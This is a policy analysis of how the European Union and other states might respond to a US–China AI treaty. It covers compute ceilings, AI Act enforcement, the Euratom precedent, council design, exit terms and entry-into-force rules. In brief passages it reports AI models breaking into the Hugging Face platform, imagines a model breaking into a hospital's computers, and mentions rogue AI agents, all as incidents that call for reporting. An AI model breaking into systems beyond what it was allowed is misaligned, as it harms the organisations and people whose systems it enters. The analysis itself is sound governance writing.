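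The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, the Union's executive, within two weeks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. It must also test the model, partly by attacking its safeguards, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold and adjust the threshold without new legislation. None of these rules caps training, and the Act does not apply to AI used only for military or national security purposes.

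These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion would risk a fine of €1.2 billion, while California's frontier AI law allows at most $1 million per violation.

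The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). It later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the Union and what they had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, so that such questions can lead to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. Staffing may limit how far the office can go, as *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models.

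In 2026 the Union amended other parts of the Act through a law called the AI Omnibus. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the law postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still took effect on schedule, so the Union kept the part of the Act that a US–China text would affect most.

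The Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation that is not part of the Union, has a separate AI convention. Its parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and give people a way to seek a remedy when AI violates their rights. It has no compute threshold, and each party can choose how to deal with private companies. The Union signed it on the day it opened for signature. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect and had none in August 2026, so for now the Union only has to avoid defeating the convention's purpose.

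### Three ways a US–China text could clash

A treaty that set minimum standards would leave the AI Act intact, because European governments could still impose stricter rules. It would threaten the Act if it also limited how strict those rules could be, for example by requiring every party to admit any model that had passed the agreed tests. Washington would have a reason to want such a clause, since the Trump administration rejects Europe's AI rules and most of the companies that must follow them are American.

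If the treaty contained that clause and covered only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a developer that had used 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> could argue that its model was exempt from the treaty's tests and that Europe could no longer impose its own. By Epoch AI's mid-2025 count, 33 models exceeded the Act's threshold, but only two were known to exceed 10<sup>26</sup>. A very low ceiling would instead prohibit models that the AI Act allows. The limit of 10<sup>24</sup> in Scher and colleagues' draft would stop the French company Mistral from training models as large as some it has already trained.

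The second possible clash is over transparency. If an American model broke into the computers of a hospital in Lyon, the AI Act would require the model's developer to inform the AI Office. A US–China text might make incident reports confidential between the two governments, leaving the company with contradictory duties. European politicians are already sensitive about this. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, a lawmaker who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the Union had learned of it from a company blog post, Yicai reports.

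Fundamental rights could be the hardest legal problem. If American and Chinese inspectors could read samples of the work done in a Frankfurt data centre to check that nobody was secretly training a model there, some of those samples would contain Europeans' private conversations with chatbots. In 2017 the Union's Court of Justice found that a planned agreement with Canada on airline passenger data breached fundamental rights, and the negotiators had to start again. The court could stop the Union from joining an AI treaty in the same way, even if every member government wanted to join.

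A treaty that left out rights would be less of a problem, because Europe could still apply its own laws. But Washington and Beijing would probably struggle to write anything about rights that Europeans liked. *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026), a brief from the Dutch institute Clingendael, notes that Chinese rules require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". If a joint safety standard covered what models may say, European governments would have reason to ask whose values it contained.

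### What European officials have said

There is no US–China treaty text for officials of the European Union or its member governments to respond to, so their likely reaction has to be inferred from what they have said about American and international rules.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier made the firmest statement on 1 July 2026, when he said of a planned technology dialogue with Washington that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). He was defending the Union's laws against American pressure, but the principle would also apply to a text that Washington and Beijing had agreed.

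A dispute in November gives a better idea of how European governments treat a text drafted by others. Pax Silica is a US-led alliance to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things that AI needs. The Union joined in June, and in November the United States proposed turning it into a wider economic security pact, due for endorsement in San Francisco on 15 November. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected to vague definitions, the American use of "superintelligence" and the risk to their freedom to regulate. They raised these concerns about a text from an ally, and would probably examine one co-written by China at least as closely. But they had accepted the original alliance, so they were objecting to particular terms and not to American leadership as such.

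EU leaders meeting in Dublin on 13 November debated how to build up Europe's AI industry while dealing with the risks, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026). Xinhua's report focused mostly on money. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of seven large computing centres costing about €30 billion and said Europe needed at least €500 billion to reach its wider goal of technological sovereignty. A government investing on that scale will be wary of a treaty that locks in the current ranking of AI powers.

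Six days later, Trump, Xi and Putin issued their declaration in Shenzhen, and European allies met in Berlin the same day. The declaration supported immunity for state officials in international courts, although the International Criminal Court has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. It did not set AI rules. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," said Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute in London, quoted in The Korea Times. Eyal is a British analyst and was talking about the courts, so his remark is not evidence of the Union's position on AI, but it does show why Europeans would be suspicious of a text from Washington and Beijing even before reading it.

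The best-known complaint about Europe's exclusion from the US–China talks is also a commentary, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, by the economist García Herrero (2026). Writing in September, she placed the Union in the "N-2" group, everyone except the two leaders. She argues that Europe has the most complete set of legal tools for slowing frontier AI, including model evaluations and incident reports, but that neither Washington nor Beijing is willing to use them. She describes rules without leverage as "a customs regime for other people's technology". In her account, the two powers would manage incidents between themselves and each lead a club of other countries, while Brussels regulated "products it does not make".

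García Herrero mainly questions whether the US and Chinese leaders would care if Europe refused a joint text. She also doubts that they will agree on one, because China is catching up and would be accepting limits just as its advantages grew. Her evidence on Europe's absence from the September summit is strong, but her evidence that Europe lacks leverage is weaker, since American labs answer the Commission's questions and want European customers.

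### How Euratom kept its own inspectors

European governments have faced a text written by two superpowers before. During the NPT talks, they clashed with the drafters mainly over inspections. Washington and Moscow wanted the IAEA to inspect every party without nuclear weapons. But in 1957 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which ran a common nuclear market and had its own inspectors.

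Euratom's five members without nuclear weapons objected to being inspected by the IAEA as well. They worried about industrial secrets and feared that the common market would split, because French plants would escape IAEA inspection and theirs would not. West Germany's chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, complained in February 1967 of "atomic complicity" between the superpowers. Moscow refused to rely on Euratom alone, because NATO allies would then be inspecting one another.

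The Americans suggested giving Euratom three years to reach an agreement with the IAEA, after which IAEA inspections would begin automatically. Euratom's members disliked the deadline because the IAEA could simply wait for it to pass. In January 1968 the superpowers filled in the blank inspection article. The new wording let states conclude inspection agreements "either individually or together with other States", so Euratom's members could negotiate as a group even though the treaty never mentioned Euratom.

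The five signed the NPT but delayed ratifying it until they had an inspection agreement they accepted. In April 1973, Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons signed one with the IAEA. Euratom's inspectors continued their inspections, and the IAEA checked their findings, partly by observing those inspections and taking its own measurements. The five ratified the NPT together in May 1975. The inspection agreement took effect in February 1977, almost seven years after the treaty did.

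West Germany and Italy won control over how others would check their compliance with the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, but no exemption from the ban itself. The Union might want the same from an AI treaty. The AI Office could inspect European developers, and an international body could check the Office's work. A French company would then not have to open its data centre to officials from the governments of its two main competitors.

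But Euratom had been inspecting nuclear plants for years before the NPT, and the AI Office has no inspectors who count chips. Delay would also be much more harmful, because if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of more than 2,000 in seven years.

West Germany also had unusually strong bargaining power. One of Moscow's main reasons for wanting the treaty was to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, so a West German refusal would have denied the Soviet Union much of what it wanted. Neither Washington nor Beijing has a comparable fear of a European superintelligence.

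### What Europe can bargain with

The Union's most obvious asset is its market of about 450 million people. EUalive's commentary *Winning the AI race while protecting our rights* argues that enforcing rights can give Europe leverage that its small AI industry cannot. That leverage depends on companies wanting to sell in the Union, and they can choose not to. In 2024 Meta withheld its Llama models that could handle images from the Union, citing unpredictable regulation.

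Governments can cut off access too. When the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, European users lost them along with everyone else. The Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, Aerdts (2026), confirmed to parliament that the cause was an American decision in which Europe had no say. Three weeks after the cutoff, the Commission was still asking for access to Mythos. If Washington made access to the best models depend on joining a treaty, the Union's market might become a weakness, because its companies and hospitals would lose the models.

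ASML's chip-making machines give Europe more direct leverage, but the Dutch government, which licenses their export, has chosen to work with Washington. The government's *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026) explains the decision partly as a way to keep the country's leading role in the chip sector. The machines also contain American components, so the government could threaten to withhold them only if it were prepared for a serious dispute with its main ally.

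Europe's regulatory experience is a smaller asset, but the drafters might need it. The US–China incident channel has no definition of an incident, while the AI Act's definition includes deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Under the code of practice that most leading Western developers have signed, a developer should report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a major security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five. Negotiators could adopt most of this without including Europe in the talks.

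Despite these assets, Europe has only a small share of frontier AI. In mid-2025, Mistral was the only company based in the Union among the twelve known developers of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The Union still lacks the chips, data centres and models to compete on equal terms, according to Euronews' *US vs China* (2026). If it refused to sign, the treaty would still cover nearly all frontier training.

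European governments also disagree among themselves. In September the leaders of eight member states joined von der Leyen and others in an international call for control of frontier models. France did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Instead, it launched its own Paris Call on 9 November, which commits supporters to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed and promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

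France and the eight may differ more over who leads than over what to do. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the September appeal as part of its groundwork, and the Dutch government published the French text the next day. Still, Washington could exploit such rivalries by negotiating with capitals separately. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* treats France's initial opposition to joining Pax Silica as a sign of Europe's fragmentation. Member states have also been slow to apply the AI Act. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of them had told the Commission which national authority would be the contact point for enforcing it.

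### Why Europe may need 28 signatures

Even if Europe were willing, it might not be able to join with one signature. Under Union law, only the Union can conclude an international agreement that may affect its common rules or change their scope. The AI Act contains such rules, so the Union alone would probably have authority over treaty articles on model testing, incident reports or sales. The Council of Europe convention followed this pattern. The Union signed it on the first day, and none of its members signed separately.

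National security remains the responsibility of each member state. A training ceiling that also bound the French defence ministry would therefore need France's own consent. A treaty that covered both national security and matters under the Union's authority would probably be a "mixed agreement", which the Union and all 27 members join. The member governments would authorise the talks, and the European Parliament would have to approve the result. Each country would then ratify it under its own constitution, in most cases through its parliament.

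Ratification can be slow, though governments can evidently move quickly when they agree on the aim. The Union, its members and Canada signed a trade agreement in October 2016, after a Belgian region had briefly blocked it. Nine years later, about ten members had still not ratified it, although most of it has applied provisionally since 2017. The Union ratified the Paris climate agreement much faster, within ten months of its adoption, when only seven members had finished their own procedures.

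A carelessly drafted treaty could prevent the Union from joining. The NPT admits only states, which is one reason Euratom needed a separate agreement. If an AI treaty did the same, member states might need the Union's permission to join the parts that affect its rules. The Union gave such permission for the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, so this requirement would add a step but need not keep them out. Drafters could avoid the problem by including a sentence that admits "regional economic integration organisations", the usual formula in treaties.

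### The case that Europe would welcome the text

Europe would benefit from a limit on the leading labs and would sacrifice little for it. The AI Act gives Brussels little control over models that American or Chinese labs keep for internal use, and only Washington or Beijing can reliably stop the labs from training them. A ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would also restrain the leading labs before it restrained Mistral, giving European developers time to catch up.

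Several officials have already asked for something close to this. Von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models on 16 September (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). The September appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models crossed agreed thresholds of ability. The Dutch government's AI strategy also accepts that managing the risks requires international agreements, according to NL Digital Government.

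The Commission has kept pushing for an international agreement despite American opposition. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in early October its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, promised to keep seeking one. Days later, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports, she called Europe's existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents. She could hold both views if she thinks the Act is sound but incidents cross borders. After the US midterm elections, Brussels renewed its efforts through the G7, the G20 and the UN, hoping that a weakened Trump would be more open to a deal, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

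On this evidence, Europe is unlikely to reject a US–China text outright if it binds the United States and China and leaves the AI Act alone, but the evidence does not show that Europe would accept any terms they wrote. The September appeal calls for countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation, and for new arrangements to build on existing international bodies. A Council with two vetoes would offer neither, and both vetoes would belong to countries whose companies Europe is trying to regulate. The Commission might well praise the ceiling at first, then spend the next few years bargaining over who would inspect whom, as Euratom's members did.

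## Treaty terms that could win other states' accession

Developing countries and European governments object mainly to who writes the rules, who inspects whom and who stays ahead in AI. Drafters could meet many of these objections by changing particular clauses. But most concessions require the United States or China to give something up, and the treaty fails if either then refuses to join.

How much the leading states can concede depends on what they expect from racing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) models two rivals deciding whether to enter an AI treaty. It finds that joining can make sense even for a country with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race, if it considers catastrophe likely enough and does not value victory too highly.

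In a simplified version, suppose the treaty is worth 1 to the leading country, winning safely is worth 1.5, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth nothing. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.96. The leader would then reject any terms that reduced the treaty's value to it by more than 4 per cent. With a 40 per cent risk, racing is worth 0.72, and the leader could give up more than a quarter of the treaty's value. Aarne and Petrie add that the country behind could offer the leader concessions to join. Washington might therefore expect concessions from Beijing while other states were asking Washington for concessions of their own.

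### When other states may amend the draft

Other states could change the text most easily between its publication and its signature. For example, the United States and China could give a conference nine months to amend anything outside the core limits by a two-thirds vote. The core limits would change only if both countries agreed. If either disliked the amended text, it could still refuse to sign.

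A consensus rule would protect the founders better, but it would also give every other delegation a veto. Talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva ended without unanimity on 9 August 1996, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026). India had blocked the text, partly because the treaty could not take effect without India's ratification. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote a month later, but India still has not signed it.

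Rules for later amendments matter as much, because a government has to consider how its duties might change. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China can amend the treaty for everyone. In an earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, any party could propose an amendment. The amendment needed the support of a third of the parties to be considered, and any single party could then block it.

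Both versions let a council change technical limits more easily than the main articles. Drafters could keep that arrangement and add a rule that entirely new duties bind only the parties that accept them. This would reassure small states, but it would leave different parties bound by different versions of the treaty.

### Seats on the council

MIRI's May 2026 summary of the draft describes a council "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the United States and China. The earlier version had 15 members, with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten states elected by region. Each member had one vote, so a majority of eight could have ordered a challenge inspection of an American or Chinese site over that government's objection, which neither leader is likely to accept.

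The test-ban treaty offers a compromise on council membership. Its text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), provides for a council of 51 states from six regions. Each region must fill at least a third of its seats on the basis of nuclear capability and related criteria, which comes to at least 20 seats across the council. One seat per region rotates alphabetically, and the regions fill the rest by rotation or election.

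An AI treaty that measured capability by computing power would reward governments for buying chips. The test-ban treaty's criteria also include how many monitoring stations a state hosts and how much it pays towards the budget. An AI treaty could similarly favour states that open their data centres to inspectors or help pay for inspections.

Voting rules could protect the founders even on a larger council. Suppose it had 11 members, the two founders and nine elected states, and could change the training ceiling only with the consent of both founders and five of the nine. Neither founder would have to accept a change it opposed, and the two could not impose one on everyone else. But decisions would be slower. The draft's emergency changes to thresholds lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them, so five elected members could let an urgent reduction expire by withholding approval.

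The treaty could also set the council's growth in advance, for example by adding one elected seat for every 20 new parties. The new council members would have votes but no individual vetoes, so the founders would have less reason to keep them out.

### Equal and unequal duties

Unequal duties can favour weaker states. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which covers chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave developing countries that used little of these chemicals ten extra years to phase them out. Richer countries later paid into a fund to help them do so. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with states that had not joined, and every UN member state has since joined.

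An AI treaty could not safely copy the ten-year delay that the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries with low consumption. Damage to the ozone layer builds up gradually, so a late start by small users did limited harm. If one training run could produce a dangerous system, exempting any country from the ceiling for ten years would defeat the ceiling's purpose.

Drafters could instead set duties by the size of each data centre. Sites with more than 10,000 H100 chips might need continuous monitoring, while those with 1,000 to 10,000 might need only an annual declaration and a visit. Smaller sites would have no duties. The same rules would apply in Ohio, Guizhou and Kenya, but most of the burden would fall on the United States and China, which have most of the large sites.

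This works only if the compute ceiling is high. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed the draft's much lower ceiling in under two weeks, so inspectors would have to monitor small sites in poor countries too.

Equal treatment would also have to cover the existing models that the draft exempts from its ceiling. The treaty could require their owners to give them the same safety tests as new models, and American companies would bear most of the cost. The founders could also apply the ceiling to themselves a year before it bound anyone else. This would partly address India's long-standing objection to the NPT, that it restricts other states more than the nuclear powers.

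### What members receive

Miotti and Wasil's 2023 proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would ban AI systems that needed more than an agreed amount of computation. Its parties would also work in good faith on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. A commentator in *International treaty for global compute caps* wondered whether that clause might make certain countries less willing to agree. Countries hoping to benefit would find the clause hard to enforce because, like the NPT's disarmament promise, it sets no amount and no date.

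A stronger clause would name a quantity. For example, the founders could reserve 1 per cent of the world's AI compute for developing countries, or about 250,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Split equally among the G77's 134 members, this would give each the use of almost 1,900 chips, compared with the 700 or so that each could buy with an equal share of the UN secretary-general's proposed fund. The hardware would cost about $8 billion at 2025 prices. Members could use the chips remotely, so the hardware would stay in data centres that inspectors already monitored.

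The recipients would then depend on governments that could cut them off. To limit that risk, the treaty could bar anyone from suspending a member's access until a council had voted that the member was in breach. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* points out that states violating the NPT can lose access to peaceful nuclear technology, and suggests that an AI treaty could similarly revoke the licences that chips need to operate. Access to chips would then be a means of enforcement as well as a benefit, but a hospital or a ministry might hesitate to rely on chips that foreigners could switch off.

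The European Union would probably care more about a clause allowing every party to keep stricter rules of its own. It would cost the founders no money, but Washington would have to give up hope of using the treaty to loosen the AI Act.

### How states may leave

Governments will hesitate to join a treaty they cannot safely leave. Finke argues that proposals to limit AI have focused on the restrictions and neglected how they would end. Finke's paper assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to limit training compute, while some less capable states do not join. It also assumes that the parties cannot shut down one another's AI development, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

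Finke compares the exit terms of earlier treaties and finds that none sets a test for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. These terms mostly cover a state that wants to leave early. The table compares the main examples with the two AI proposals. Finke gives the NPT's notice period for withdrawal as six months, but Article X requires three.

| Agreement | Duration | Terms for leaving | Who has left |
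|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years or so | Two years' notice, no reason needed | Japan |
| NPT, 1968 | 25 years, then extended indefinitely | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | North Korea, though many states dispute this |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events | United States |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | One year's notice, after the first three years | United States, twice |
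| Treaty banning nuclear weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 12 months' notice; a state at war stays bound until the war ends | Nobody |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Unlimited | 12 months' notice, citing extraordinary events, and removal of AI hardware | – |
| Finke's recommendation | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Four months' notice, citing extraordinary events | – |

Finke then rates possible conditions for raising the compute limit. The most important criterion is accuracy, meaning how well a condition tracks the real risk, followed by respect for sovereignty, ease of verification and precedent. A fixed date is easy to verify but scores low on accuracy. Progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope scores high on accuracy, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

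Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement under which a new organisation would propose the conditions. If the parties could not agree on them by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. The four-month notice period for withdrawal is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that a party that saw an outsider start to build one could leave in time to respond. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

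Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would make leaving much harder. During the 12 months' notice, a departing state would have to surrender or disable all its chip clusters larger than 16 H100s, along with its advanced chip-making equipment. If the state later seemed to be working towards superintelligence, the remaining parties could still use force against it. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the treaty's limits, such as a years-long record of solving safety problems, but the draft does not include them.

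The two proposals also differ in what happens if the leaders disagree. Under Finke's, either leader could refuse an extension and the limits would end after five years, whereas under the Scher draft, either could block an amendment and the limits would continue. A fixed term gives other states a date at which to bargain, as the NPT's 25-year term did in 1995. But Finke acknowledges that developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the final years preparing to expand.

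The draft's exit terms are especially harsh for smaller states because the Council can change their duties without their consent. France might join under one ceiling, but if the two founders then lowered it, France could leave only by giving up chips it had owned before joining. The United States would formally have the same duty, but other parties would struggle to enforce it.

A compromise would let a departing state keep its original chips under continued inspection but require it to return any it had received as a member. A state could leave on four months' notice if the council had changed its duties over its objection, and on 12 months' notice otherwise. The drawback is that more chips would remain with states outside the treaty.

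### When the treaty would start

A treaty's rule for entry into force determines who can keep it from taking effect. The Paris Agreement needed at least 55 parties that together produced an estimated 55 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions. It met both conditions on 5 October 2016 and took effect thirty days later, according to the United Nations' *Paris Agreement Entry into Force* (2016).

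The test-ban treaty instead names 44 states that must all ratify. These states had nuclear research or power reactors when governments negotiated the treaty, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the treaty had 179 parties by August 2026, but nine of the 44 were not among them, including the United States, China and India. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

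Suppose the United States has 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 20 per cent and all other states 10 per cent. A country can single-handedly block a share-based rule if all other countries' combined share is below the threshold.

| Rule | If the United States stays out | If China stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 55 states with 55% of compute | Cannot start: the others have 30% | Can start: the others have 80% |
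| 55 states with 25% of compute | Can start, if China and states with half of the remaining compute join | Can start |
| 55 states with 85% of compute | Cannot start | Cannot start |
| 44 named states, including both leaders | Cannot start | Cannot start |
| United States, China and any 40 others | Cannot start | Cannot start |

The Paris formula would give the United States a veto but not China, so China would almost certainly reject it. No single state could block the Paris Agreement, because even China, the largest emitter, produced only about 20 per cent of emissions. With a threshold of 25 per cent, an AI treaty could take effect even if one of the two leaders stayed out, but it would then restrain one while the other kept building.

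Raising the threshold to 85 per cent would give both leaders a veto, but governments would first have to agree on each state's share. They might argue over whether an American company's chips in Malaysia count as American or Malaysian, and over how many smuggled chips China has. Naming the two leaders in the treaty avoids this calculation, but naming 42 other states as well would let any of them hold it up. The last rule in the table, which resembles the NPT's, is therefore better.

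That rule could still delay the treaty indefinitely if Washington or Beijing did not ratify. Under the test-ban treaty, states that have ratified can hold a conference to examine the delay, according to UNODA's *History of the Treaty*, but they cannot bring the treaty into force without the missing states. An AI treaty could also let the states that had ratified vote, after two years, to apply the articles on chip registers and incident reports among themselves. The training ceiling would take effect only after both the United States and China had ratified.

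### A core from two governments and the rest from many

Drafters could combine these terms in sequence. Washington and Beijing would first agree on the ceiling, which training it covers and how they would inspect each other, and would apply these terms provisionally to themselves. They would then publish those articles and leave the rest of the treaty blank, much as the superpowers left the NPT's inspection article blank in August 1967. Over the next nine months, a conference would write the articles on elected council seats, inspections elsewhere, incident reports, benefits and exit. The treaty would enter into force once the United States, China and any forty other states had ratified it.

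The ceiling determines how much every other state gives up, and it is the clause those states could not change. If the founders set it at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, council seats and free computing time might not persuade India or France to join. A ceiling near the frontier would be easier to accept.

The founders would also have less reason to make concessions once their limits on each other were working, because they would already have most of what they wanted. Other states could ask that those provisional limits expire after three years unless the wider treaty had taken effect. The founders would then need an agreement with the others to keep their limits, but if the conference failed, the only limits in force would expire.
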